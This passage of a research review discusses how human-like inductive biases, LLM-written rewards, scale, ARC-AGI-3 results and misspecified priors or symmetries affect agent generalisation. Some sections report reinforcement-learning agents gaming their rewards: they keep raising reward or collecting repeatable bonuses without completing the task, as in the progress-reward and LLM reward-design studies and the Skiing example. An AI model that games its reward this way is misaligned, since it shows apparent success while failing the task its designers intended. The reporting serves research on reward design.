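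*Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills transfer to changed tasks. A simulated robot learned five tasks, such as swapping two blocks or pouring particles into a bowl, by imitating 12 demonstrations of each. A language-model agent divided the demonstrations into skills and trained several policies for each skill, each with a different built-in assumption about what the skill depends on. For example, one assumption might be that grasping depends only on the gripper's position relative to the object. A second language-model agent read descriptions of these policies and chose which to use at each stage.

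In 40 trials, the researchers moved the objects beyond the range of the demonstrations. In another 16, the robot had to combine skills in new ways, by skipping or reordering them or by starting one from an unfamiliar situation.

| How the robot acted | Success with moved objects | New combinations solved |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for each whole task | 10% | not tested |
| Skills in the demonstrated order | 22.5% | 1 of 16 |
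| Agent chose skills, knowing only their names | 20% | 2 of 16 |
| Agent also knew each policy's test results | 45% | 3 of 16 |
| Agent also knew each policy's assumptions and limits | 50% | 8 of 16 |

Dividing the tasks into skills gave only a modest gain until the agent knew when each policy was likely to work. In one new combination, the robot had to put back a full container without pouring it out, but the demonstrations only showed it returning an empty one. According to its description, the policy ignored the particles, so the agent concluded that the policy would also work with a full container, and it did.

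The numbers are small, however. Of the 16 new combinations, the agent succeeded on six only with the full descriptions and on one only without them. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. More information could also mislead the agent. In a task with a covered peg, it succeeded on moved objects 8 out of 8 times without the test results and the extra policies based on them, but 1 out of 8 times with them. The tests had used only starting positions from the demonstrations, so they ranked the policies wrongly for other positions.

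### Language models that write the reward

Language models are trained on a lot of text about how people do things, so they can suggest subgoals for a task that no expert has analysed. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to divide robot tasks into steps of the form "verb + noun". The steps for picking up an object and placing it somewhere were "move to object", "grasp object", "move to goal" and "release object".

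The model also wrote code that identifies the current step and measures progress, counting each finished step as 1 and the current one as a fraction. If the robot has finished two steps and is halfway through the third, its progress is 2.5. The system uses progress as the potential $\Phi$ and adds a bonus for completing the task. It also gives the policy a numerical representation of the current step's name.

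On two difficult tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, this method succeeded nearly every time, while the methods Zhang and colleagues compared it with stayed below 15%. The potential form was important. When the researchers instead gave the robot its progress directly as a reward at every step, its success rate rose and then fell during training, even as its total reward kept increasing. As in Skiing, the agent could get a high reward without finishing the task.

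The step names helped with new tasks. A policy trained to open a faucet then had to close a drawer and press two kinds of button without further training. It lost less of its performance than policies trained by the other methods, and considerably less than the same system without step names. The step "move to object" is useful in all of these tasks, and its shared name lets the policy treat the situations as similar.

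Language models do not always write useful rewards. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, descriptions of grid tasks and asked it for reward functions in any form. One common failure was a bonus that the agent could collect repeatedly without completing the task. Another was code that misinterpreted the information the game supplied. On a task that required crossing a gap in lava, agents trained with the model's first reward function succeeded 38.2% of the time, compared with 64.4% for agents trained with no added reward.

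Wang and colleagues therefore ran a short training session, checked the results for signs of failure, and asked the model to revise its code, up to three times. For instance, a high reward with a low success rate suggested that the agent was collecting bonuses without completing the task. On a larger task, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the success rate rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. On the lava task, it reached 54.4%, still below the rate with no added reward.

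It is less clear that diagnosis caused the improvement. Much of the gain remained when the model received only a list of common mistakes. When the first attempt had equally detailed instructions, six comparisons across two tasks and three models, including the much stronger Claude Opus 5, found no statistically significant difference between one attempt and repeated revision after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing four reward functions and selecting among them was also competitive with revising one. In the key task, results varied far more between reward functions than between training runs with the same function, which helps explain why choosing among several is useful.

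### Deciding what counts as similar

People assume that things that look alike act alike, but which similarities matter depends on the goal. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has learned from demonstrations to pack a paintbrush for an art class. It then sees a toothbrush and some modelling clay. The toothbrush is more like the paintbrush in looks and name, but the person would want the clay packed.

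GIFT shows GPT-4o both the person's demonstrations and some ordinary robot movements in the same scenes, and asks what the person was trying to do. The answer might be "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, the model uses this answer to match each one to an object from training or to mark it as irrelevant. If $R$ is the reward function learned from the demonstrations and $f$ is this matching, the robot scores a new sequence of actions $\xi$ as

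$$\tilde{R}(\xi) = R(f(\xi))$$

Packing the clay therefore earns what packing the paintbrush would have earned. The learned reward function itself does not change.

Amin and colleagues tested how often the method correctly predicted which of two action sequences a person would prefer, using more than 50 new objects. It beat the next best method by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% on two simpler tasks. The alternatives measured similarity by appearance, by wording, or by prompting the language model to match objects without first identifying the person's intention. The experiments tested whether rewards generalise to new objects, not whether an agent could learn a new policy from those rewards.

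### Letting an AI agent design the assumption

Jiang and colleagues also tested the built-in assumptions separately, on six simulated tasks such as opening a drawer. The robot again learned by imitation, this time from 2, 5, 10 or 20 demonstrations of each task. A language-model agent proposed three assumptions and wrote the code to build each into a policy. The researchers ran each policy from a set of development starting positions, kept the best one, and tested it from other starting positions.

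With two demonstrations, an ordinary policy succeeded in 29.0% of out-of-distribution tests, and a policy with a fixed assumption about the relations between objects succeeded in 37.9%. The first assumption the agent proposed beat the fixed one by 18.1 to 22.5 points, depending on the number of demonstrations. Choosing the best of three proposals added another 10.2 to 24.0 points. The agent then received the development results and proposed a fourth assumption, which added 2.9 to 12.1 points when included among the choices and brought success with two demonstrations to 89.6%.

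One of these revisions removed a shortcut. The robot had to pick up a ring-shaped nut and place it on a peg, and in the five demonstrations the nut's position was correlated with the peg's. The first policy failed when the researchers broke this correlation. The language-model agent then revised the policy so that the peg's position had less influence until the robot had lifted the nut, and success rose from 41.25% to 93.75%. People know they can pick something up without considering where it will go, but the agent made this assumption only after seeing the failures.

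### A human bias or a plausible guess?

Kumar and colleagues compared their tile-game agents with people, whereas the studies of language models mostly measured whether a robot or game-playing agent succeeded. An agent's success doesn't show that a person would have made the same suggestion as the model, and a very human suggestion can still lead to failure, as in Skiing.

It is also hard to tell how much came from the model. Zhang and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o already gave "move to object", "grasp object" and "move to goal" as examples, along with typical ways to measure progress, so people had supplied most of the steps for picking and placing. The model contributed more of the code, but the printed sample, which looks reasonable, contains mistakes. For the first step, the code should compare the gripper's current distance from the object with its starting distance, but it calculates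 both from the gripper's current position, so progress stays at zero until the object moves. When the task is complete, the code sets total progress to 1, although the total may have been close to 3 a moment earlier.

If the functions used in training had similar mistakes, the potential form would have limited the harm, because the rewards from even a badly chosen potential cancel out around a loop. A bad potential can still slow learning, however, and *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which puts a language model's judgements into the same form, warns that the slowdown can be arbitrarily large.

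Amin and colleagues checked the model's suggestion most directly by comparing the intention it inferred with the true one. The inferred intentions were closer in meaning to the truth than a generic statement such as "the human prefers to move objects", but that is an easy standard to meet. Intentions that are close in meaning can also cover different objects. For example, "pack art supplies" includes modelling clay, but "set aside painting supplies" does not. The results for matching individual objects are therefore more informative. The simulated tests also used a reward function defined by the researchers in place of a real person's preferences.

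Jiang and colleagues fixed every design before the final tests, so the agent could not adjust its assumptions to fit the answers. But the development positions varied the same two features of each task as the final tests, and included combinations and distances missing from the demonstrations. Choosing among proposals therefore helped partly because the development positions gave new evidence about the kinds of change to expect. The researchers had chosen which features would vary, so some of the human knowledge came from the test design rather than from the language model.

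## Could more data and computation do the same work?

In most of the experiments so far, agents got their human assumptions from a designer or from human data. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that designers who build in such assumptions are repeating an old mistake. Over 70 years of AI research, he writes, general methods that exploit growing computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

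### Sutton's argument

In chess, one of Sutton's examples, many researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. Sutton describes similar histories in speech recognition and computer vision.

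In each case, researchers build their knowledge into a program, which improves at once. Its progress then levels off, and eventually a method based on search and learning overtakes it. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation. During a single research project, the available computation hardly changes, so adding knowledge seems to be the only way to do better. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, but a program full of hand-written knowledge is often too complicated to take advantage of it.

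Sutton lists "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" among the things researchers should not build in. This is close to Spelke's list of what infants know. Sutton thinks the world is too complex for people to write down, so researchers should build agents that can discover its structure for themselves. He doesn't say that these ideas are false.

Go offers good evidence for this view. The program AlphaGo learned from human games, used hand-made features and exploited the board's symmetries. Its successor AlphaZero did without all three, yet it played Go better and could also learn chess and shogi, as Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) recount in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

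But Go suits this approach unusually well. A program can play against itself as often as the computer allows, whereas a robot learning to lift blocks has to wait for each block to move. Winning is also the real goal of the game, rather than a cue that accompanies the goal in training. In the corridor, extra training with the target in cell 7 doesn't change the odds between the two rules, however much is added. Sutton's examples show that computation makes programs better at what their designers score, but not which rule a program will follow when two rules score the same.

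### Replacing heuristics with learned components

Hessel and colleagues tested part of Sutton's claim directly. Deep agents for Atari games usually rely on several heuristics that engineers chose because they work well on those games. The researchers built an agent that learned or adjusted each one for itself. They then put back one heuristic at a time and compared the results on 57 games, with eight training runs per game.

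| What engineers had fixed by hand | What the adaptive agent did | Adaptive version compared with the heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Every action repeats four times | Chose how long to repeat each action | Almost as good |
| One discount rate for all games | Adjusted the rate during training | Slightly better |
| Rewards cut to between −1 and 1 | Rescaled its estimates of future reward | Clearly worse |
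| Small grey pictures, four at a time | Used full colour pictures and a network with memory | Better |

Cutting rewards to a fixed range, or clipping, keeps the agent's updates at a similar size in every game. It also changes the goal. If a game pays 1 point for a pellet and 100 for a prize, an agent with clipped rewards values them equally, so it prefers two pellets to one prize. The adaptive agent instead tracks the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its returns, learns a normalised value $n(s)$ for each state, and converts it back:

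$$v(s) = \mu + \sigma\, n(s)$$

With a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 50, a normalised value of 0.4 represents 220 points. Normalising preserves the difference in value between a pellet and a prize. Clipping still worked better overall, apparently because collecting rewards frequently is a good strategy in many Atari games, but the adaptive agent did much better on several, including Centipede.

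A smaller experiment shows why fixing the number of times an agent repeats each action can be fragile. An agent moves around a ring of 11 states, numbered 0 to 10, and earns a reward only if it stops in state 10. If it repeats every move five times, it lands there after two choices. If it repeats every move four times, it overshoots twice and needs eight choices. An agent that learned how often to repeat its actions soon found a suitable number.

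Hessel and colleagues then tested both kinds of agent on 28 simulated control tasks, without tuning either one for them. The adaptive agent did much better than the agent with the Atari heuristics, and on average it even beat an agent that other researchers had tuned for these tasks. Rewards in the tasks lie between 0 and 1, so clipping them changes nothing. The Atari heuristics must have hurt performance in some other way, such as through the fixed discount rate or the fixed repeats. The experiment can't show which, because it changed all of the heuristics together.

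The results support Sutton's view that hand-made choices transfer badly, but they don't show that an agent can do without any bias. Agents that used raw rewards, or did not discount future ones, did very poorly on Atari. The heuristics in this study are also quite different from the assumptions people bring to a game. None of them concerns objects or causes, and Hessel and colleagues acknowledge that other inductive biases may still prove useful. They also did not vary the amount of computation systematically, so they did not test whether built-in knowledge that helps at first begins to hurt performance as computation grows.

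### Convolution and attention are also assumptions

Even the general methods that Sutton favours have some assumptions built in. He notes that modern vision networks use only "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing everywhere in a picture, and Dubey and colleagues used this to explain why their agent relied on visual similarity.

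Attention, the central mechanism in language models, also builds in a weak form of the assumption that the world consists of things and relations between them. It applies the same learned comparison to every pair of items in the input, so what the network learns about one pair can apply to others.

People still have to judge where a bias like convolution belongs. Hessel and colleagues intended their agent to be general, but they removed its convolutional layers for their control tasks because the input was a list of measurements with no spatial layout. With those layers, the agent would have treated neighbouring numbers in the list as neighbouring points in space.

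Someone who agrees with Sutton can answer that these assumptions are acceptable because they are broad. Convolution suits almost any photograph, and networks that use it keep improving with more data and computation, whereas a hand-written list of relations for Pong helps only with Pong. This is reasonable, but it changes the question from whether to build in assumptions to how specific they should be. IMPALA, for example, received no list of objects but coped better with the HackAtari changes than the other pixel-based agents. ORBiT's relative coordinates fall in between, since measuring from the player suits many tasks but someone has to choose the anchor.

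### Varied training and what it leaves unchanged

A designer who distrusts built-in assumptions can instead use a program to generate thousands of training levels with different layouts, an approach called procedural generation. The designer hopes that a rule tied to one layout will fail often enough for the agent to drop it.

Varied training levels help only if the shortcut fails in some of them. The 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin always on the right gave the agent plenty of evidence about enemies and platforms, but none about whether the reward came from the coin or the right-hand wall.

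*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) describes a task that isolates this problem. An agent starts somewhere on a line with a reward in the middle. At its starting point it sees a sign pointing left or right towards the reward, and after that it sees nothing useful. If the agent trains from two starting points near the reward, one on each side, and remembers only which sign it saw, it can then reach the reward from any distance.

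Suppose both training starts are on the same side, one near the reward and one far away. The agent still has two starting points, and it also practices longer distances. But it never sees one of the signs, so it can't learn what to do when that sign appears. The designer needs to know that direction matters more than distance, which is an assumption about the structure of the task.

With enough data, a developer may not need to know this. The developer can have a model repeatedly generate tasks of a certain kind, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), this can produce millions of tasks and cover a domain so densely that the trained model has little left to adapt to. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. When it tested Google's Gemini 3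 on them, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' mapping from numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the puzzles nor the mapping.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to make this kind of preparation harder. It has 135 games, 110 of them private. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player has a handful of keys and sometimes a pointer. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal.

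The games are meant to require only core knowledge, such as the assumptions about objects and agents that Spelke studies in infants, and basic geometry and physics. They avoid numbers, letters, pictures of familiar things like keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Compared with the experiments by Dubey and colleagues, they remove the meanings of objects but keep the objects. The designers also tried to make the games different from one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions.

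A player's score depends on the number of actions used. If a human reference player needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the human. An agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total, so an agent that matched people on the first level of every such game and got no further would score 6.7%.

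The human reference is roughly the median player among those who completed the level. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The statement "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" is therefore true because of how the games were selected, and does not mean that a typical person can finish every game. People and models received the same information, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains.

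At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Google's and OpenAI's best models scored 0.40% and 0.20%. These scores are far below what an agent would get for playing just the opening levels well.

### From under 1% to 100%

Scores rose quickly during the year. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where the model's only memory is the notes it keeps. It scored 99.9% on an adapted setup that preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses long histories, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% on an adapted setup.

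In the most detailed comparison with people, GPT-6 Astra on the adapted setup used fewer actions than the human reference on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures may not be exact, because Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after publishing its results.

The comparison counts actions but not the effort behind them. The model can reason for as long as its budget allows before each move. The run that scored 96.0% cost \$17,332 for 55 games, or about \$315 a game, while people were paid about \$13 for each game they tried and \$5 more if they solved it. People therefore had a reason to finish quickly, but not necessarily to save moves. Even so, Tsividis and colleagues found that deep agents often needed more than 100 times as much experience as people, while on these games a general-purpose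 model needed about half as much as people did.

The rise also shows that a low score doesn't always mean an agent lacks the right assumptions. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. No leading model had previously got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol's weights had not changed, so its earlier failures in that game had more to do with memory than with missing knowledge of objects.

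### What the models do in these games

GPT-6 Astra's notes look surprisingly like the theories that EMPA's designers wrote by hand. They list objects, their positions, how they interact and what to do next. One note records the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. When ARC Prize let the model write and run code, the model wrote small programs for each game. In a maze game with guards, it started with a pathfinding program, added rules for combat, then modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened.

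The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he considers these notes a vindication of that view. But nobody had to build the notes' format into the model, so Sutton could also cite them as support for his own view. Marcus adds that no one yet knows how robust the ability is.

A few months earlier, adding structure from outside the model had made a large difference. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, a system that makes a model identify the objects in a game, write the rules as a program, test the program against past observations and plan with it. Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model's weights. The structure doesn't account for all of the gain, because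 these games are easier than the private ones, and the system reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

This looks like the start of Sutton's pattern, in which human structure helps at first and a general method later works without it. The foundation expects the best ideas of this kind to end up inside the models. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which researchers first added from outside.

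Systems with less computation still get help from people. ARC Prize describes one entry to its competition in which hard-coded rules make exploratory clicks favour small, rare-coloured shapes that look like buttons. This is close to the assumption that distinct things are worth exploring. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) presents an entry with no learned exploration policy. Its agents test ideas about a game's rules with short series of actions and keep files of confirmed and rejected ideas. The entry used an open model on a single graphics processor and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. Frieder attributes this score to the combined effect of many design choices.

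### Did the models do without human biases or absorb them?

One reading of these results is that scale made human biases unnecessary. General training followed by more reasoning during play produced agents that learn new games from little experience. On this view, an agent needs no particular assumptions about objects if it can consider and test enough hypotheses.

The models may instead have learned people's assumptions from human writing. They were trained on a great deal of it before they were given the games, and it is full of descriptions of things that move, block, chase and open. Some of their mistakes fit this explanation well. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists three common failures of earlier models, one of which was mistaking a new game for a familiar one. The player who took an object for a Mario teleport pipe made the same sort of mistake.

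Both readings can be partly true. Sutton objects to researchers writing their assumptions into agents, not to agents learning them. If the models absorbed human biases from text, he would be right about the method, and the case for human biases would also stand, because the agents would be using them. Developers may also have trained the models on many similar games. The foundation tries to discount such preparation in its official results, but it can't inspect the companies' training data.

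ARC-AGI-3 can't separate these explanations, because every game respects core knowledge. A better test would add games that break it but have equally short rules. In one, a block might fall apart whenever it moves, and in another, two objects might affect each other only from a distance. People should need more actions on these games than on the ordinary ones. A model that slowed down on the same games as people would probably share their assumptions, while one that learned both kinds equally fast would have found a more general way to learn.

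Researchers could also train two models of the same size, one on human writing and one on data that people did not write, such as computer-generated programs or plain video, and count the actions each needs on new games. The video network that Aw and colleagues trained learned the boundaries of objects without any text, so a model might acquire some human-like assumptions from the world itself. If a model trained without text still learned new games as fast as people, that would be strong evidence that human writing isn't needed. The comparison would be expensive at the scale of the leading models, though smaller models might show a trend.

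### When a smaller description needs less data

Some agents have limited experience and can't train on most of the internet before they start. For these agents, theory gives some idea of when structure reduces the data needed. Mustakim and Lehnert study agents that sort all their experiences into a limited number of abstract states and treat experiences in the same state alike.

Their example is the children's game of "hot and cold" on an endless grid. After each step, the agent learns only whether it has moved closer to the goal or further away. The last few steps and answers are enough to tell which way to go, so the agent doesn't need to know where it is. The researchers worked out the best actions for starting points within three steps of the goal, then tested those actions from 50 steps away.

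An agent that remembered only one or two steps made many mistakes because it could not tell the direction. Remembering four steps worked best, and performance fell with longer memories. Each step combines one of four possible moves with one of two possible answers, so a memory of four steps can take up to $8^4 = 4{,}096$ forms and a memory of six steps up to $8^6 = 262{,}144$. Many of the long sequences in the test had never appeared in training, and when the agent met one, it had to act at random.

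Mustakim and Lehnert also derive a limit on how much reward an agent loses in the new situation. With $n$ abstract states, $m$ actions and $T$ steps of training, the loss is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{n^m} + \frac{T}{T+n-1}\,\varepsilon + \frac{n-1}{T+n-1} + B$$

The first term is the loss from grouping together experiences that need different actions, and it shrinks as the number of states grows. The second reflects remaining errors, of size $\varepsilon$, about states the agent has learned. The third reflects the risk of meeting a state the agent did not encounter in training. With 1,000 training steps, this term is about 0.01 for 11 states but 0.5 for 1,001 states. $B$ stands for real differences between training and test.

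So the best size depends on how much experience the agent can get. With more training steps, an agent can handle more states, which fits Sutton's claim that data and computation can replace built-in structure. But no amount of training removes $B$. The formula also assumes that all patterns of visits to the abstract states are equally likely, which is a strong simplification, so its numbers are not predictions for real tasks.

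A small description also has to be the right one. In the corridor, an agent with a single abstract state does the same thing everywhere, so it learns "go right", which is enough to earn full reward in training. To follow "go to the target", an agent needs at least two states, one for a target on the left and one for a target on the right. In the game of hot and cold, the researchers decided what the agent should remember, and they leave the design of agents that learn good abstractions to future work.

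Splitting a situation into separate variables is another way to make its description smaller. Schwarcz (2026), in *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, asks what an agent loses when it treats variables that affect one another as independent. Bright light, for instance, suggests a different time of day in summer than in winter. Suppose an observer who considers season and time together is 90% sure that it is early morning, while one who treats them separately is stuck at 50%. The loss, which Schwarcz calls factorisation regret, is the divergence between the two beliefs:

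$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

An agent could avoid this loss by learning every combination of variables, but there are too many. A hundred variables already form 4,950 pairs. Schwarcz instead had a network learn a set of numbers for each variable and calculate how two variables interact from their sets. The network received only right-or-wrong feedback on its answers, and it also learned to predict its observations.

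To test whether the network could generalise to new combinations of variables, Schwarcz set aside a tenth of the variables. During training, each situation contained at most one of these, and the network never had to report its value. The test situations consisted entirely of set-aside variables, in combinations the network had not seen. The network handled them well, but only if the simulated world contained enough variables. With too few, it learned the variables it trained on but could not transfer what it had learned to the set-aside ones. The built-in structure made it possible to generalise to new combinations, but the network still needed varied experience to learn how the variables interact.

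## What happens when the bias is wrong?

The assumptions that help people learn a new game can also mislead them. Dubey and colleagues made a small game with a robot, a princess and extra rewards hidden in the empty space. All 30 people who played it assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward, because it wandered into the hidden rewards before reaching the princess.

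The players had a misspecified bias, one that favours a structure the task does not have. Their guess was reasonable, since nothing on the screen indicated hidden rewards and the princess would have been the goal in most games. The researchers told players in the main experiments to finish as quickly as possible. If these 30 people had the same instruction, they followed it, and the score measured something else. The researchers also designed the game to defeat this one assumption, so the factor of four is little evidence of how often people's assumptions fail elsewhere.

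A wrong assumption does less damage when the player can keep playing. In the version of the larger game where dangers looked like treats, people took longer than with plain blocks, but they learned from their deaths and finished. In the princess game, acting on the assumption ended the attempt before the player could see any evidence against it.

### How quickly evidence overturns a wrong prior

Suppose a player starts with odds of 99 to 1 against there being hidden rewards, and there are some. Suppose also that each observation the player makes is twice as likely if hidden rewards exist as if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of hidden rewards after $n$ observations are

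$$\frac{1}{99} \times 2^n$$

After six observations the odds are 64 to 99, so the player still believes the wrong hypothesis. After seven they are 128 to 99, which gives the truth a probability of 56%. After eleven the player is 95% sure of the truth. If the initial odds were a million to one against the truth, 20 observations would make it more likely than not, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds.

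With a hard bias, which sets the prior to zero, the odds after $n$ observations are still $0 \times 2^n = 0$. The odds also stay fixed if the agent never explores. Everything on the direct path to the princess looks the same whether or not there are rewards elsewhere, so each observation multiplies the odds by 1 instead of 2.

A soft bias can cause this second problem if it is strong enough. Suppose looking around lowers a player's score by 0.02 and finding a hidden reward raises it by 3. A player who thinks there is a 1% chance of finding one expects to gain 0.03 from it, so looking is worthwhile. At 0.1%, the expected gain is only 0.003, so the player doesn't look, learns nothing, and makes the same choice in the next game. A player who expected to play 100 of these games and could use the discovery in all of them might still look, since the expected gain would be about 0.3.

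### What a slightly wrong prior costs

Most wrong priors are less extreme than these. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, calculated how much reward an agent can lose when its prior differs a little from the true frequencies of different tasks. The agent chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. It uses Thompson sampling: at each step it draws one guess about the averages from its posterior and takes the option that is best according to that guess. Over $H$ steps, the wrong prior costs at most

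$$2H^2 \varepsilon B$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible difference between the options' average rewards. The distance between the two priors, $\varepsilon$, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event.

$H$ is squared because it is a factor in both the chance of a changed choice and the resulting loss. At each step, the wrong prior changes the agent's choice with an average probability of at most $2\varepsilon$, so the chance that it changes any choice during the task is at most $2H\varepsilon$. If the prior does change a choice, the agent loses at most $B$ on each of $H$ steps, or $HB$ in total.

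Suppose one of two levers always pays 1 and the other pays nothing. The left lever is the good one in 90% of games, but the agent believes the figure is 89%, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. With ten pulls, the loss is at most $2 \times 100 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 2$. The actual loss averages only 0.008, because the agent's chance of winning on its first pull is 81.2% instead of 82%, and after that pull it knows which lever pays.

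The limit is so much higher because it has to cover harder tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that when there are many more options than steps, a slightly wrong prior can reduce the agent's reward by about $H^2\varepsilon/2$, so no general limit can grow more slowly than the square of $H$. For long tasks, the limit is uninformative. With 100 pulls of the levers, it is 200, but the agent can't lose more than 100.

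A wrong bias may matter less in very long tasks. If the prior gives the real situation some small probability (a "grain of truth"), a Bayesian agent should eventually find the best policy. But Simchowitz and colleagues point out that many tasks are short. A news site may have only a few chances to recommend an article before a new visitor leaves. Players in the princess game also had only one attempt each.

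These results also apply only to agents whose choices change gradually with their beliefs. An algorithm that picks a particular option whenever that option has any chance of being the best could behave completely differently after a tiny change to its prior. For most deep reinforcement learning agents, which are not Bayesian, the formula is at best a rough guide.

### When a built-in symmetry is false

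Designers often build in an assumption as a symmetry, such as the rule that an agent in a mirrored corridor should take the mirrored action. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) analyses what happens when a network has a symmetry that the task lacks. Suppose a network that reads digits must give the same answer when a picture is turned upside down. This symmetry is correct for a 0, but incorrect for a 6, because an upside-down 6 is a 9. For a 4 it is "extrinsic", meaning that it concerns pictures the network will never be given, since people don't write 4s upside down.

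An incorrect symmetry sets a minimum error that training cannot remove. Suppose a network has to treat mirror images alike, and it classifies four pictures that form two mirror-image pairs. The pictures in the first pair need different answers and appear 40% and 30% of the time. The pictures in the second pair need the same answer and make up the remaining 30%. The network gives one answer for both pictures in the first pair, so at best it gets the more common one right and the other wrong, which is an error rate of 30%.

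In general, the symmetry sorts all possible inputs into groups that must receive the same answer. The network's error is at least

$$\sum_{\text{groups}} \left( \text{frequency of the group} - \text{frequency of its most common answer} \right)$$

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong bias on printed digits, using a network built to ignore quarter turns and reflections. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so in theory the network could get at most half of the 6s and 9s right. It got 63% of the 6s and 76% of the 9s, because in some fonts an upside-down 9 is not quite a 6. An ordinary network got about 95% of each. The two networks did about equally well on the other digits, so the bias lowered accuracy only where the symmetry was false.

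In another experiment, a simulated robot was trained by imitation on two tasks. In the stacking task, it put a triangle on a cube, and mirroring the scene mirrored the correct movement. In the sorting task, it had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, whichever side they started on. A network with built-in mirror symmetry can't tell left from right, so it can do no better than chance at sorting. If a fraction $c$ of the tasks are stacking, its success rate is at most $0.5 + 0.5c$, or 75% when the two tasks are equally common. The measured results were close to this limit, while an ordinary network did about equally well on every mixture.

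Extrinsic symmetries are harder to judge. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), an earlier paper that introduced the three categories, calls an incorrect symmetry "necessarily detrimental to learning" but suggests that an extrinsic one may help. Wang and colleagues found a case where an extrinsic symmetry hurts. They gave the robot only the sorting job, divided shades of grey into ten bands, and coloured the left half of the table from the odd-numbered bands and the right half from the even-numbered ones. A mirrored table would have the shades on the wrong sides, so it never appeared.

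The network with the symmetry built in succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary network, even though no training example contradicted the symmetry. The ordinary network could distinguish left from right directly, while the symmetric one had to learn to do so from the shades of grey.

### How a local mistake spreads

In reinforcement learning, an assumption that fails in one place can distort the agent's judgement of other places. The agent estimates the value of each state partly from the value of the state that comes next, so errors travel backwards along its routes. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, calculated how far they can grow. If a false symmetry distorts a single step of this calculation by at most $\delta$, the final estimates are off by at most

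$$\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

An error of 0.1 can grow to 1 with a discount rate $\gamma$ of 0.9, and to 10 with a rate of 0.99. It grows this large only if the agent encounters the error at every step.

In one experiment, an agent moves through a grid knowing its own position and the goal's, but not where the obstacles are. Without obstacles, rotating the whole scene by 90 degrees also rotates the correct move. An obstacle breaks this symmetry because the rotated route may run into it. As the number of obstacles grew, an agent with strict rotational symmetry got worse much faster than an agent without it.

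### A true assumption that does not help

An assumption can also be true but badly applied. ORBiT, the agent that measures every position from one chosen object, normally uses the player as this anchor. Shifting the scene provably doesn't affect the agent, whichever object in the scene is the anchor. To test whether the benefits also hold for any anchor, Derstroff and colleagues retrained their agents with other anchors in Tag, the game of catching a moving target among five distractors. The table gives the average number of catches in 500 steps.

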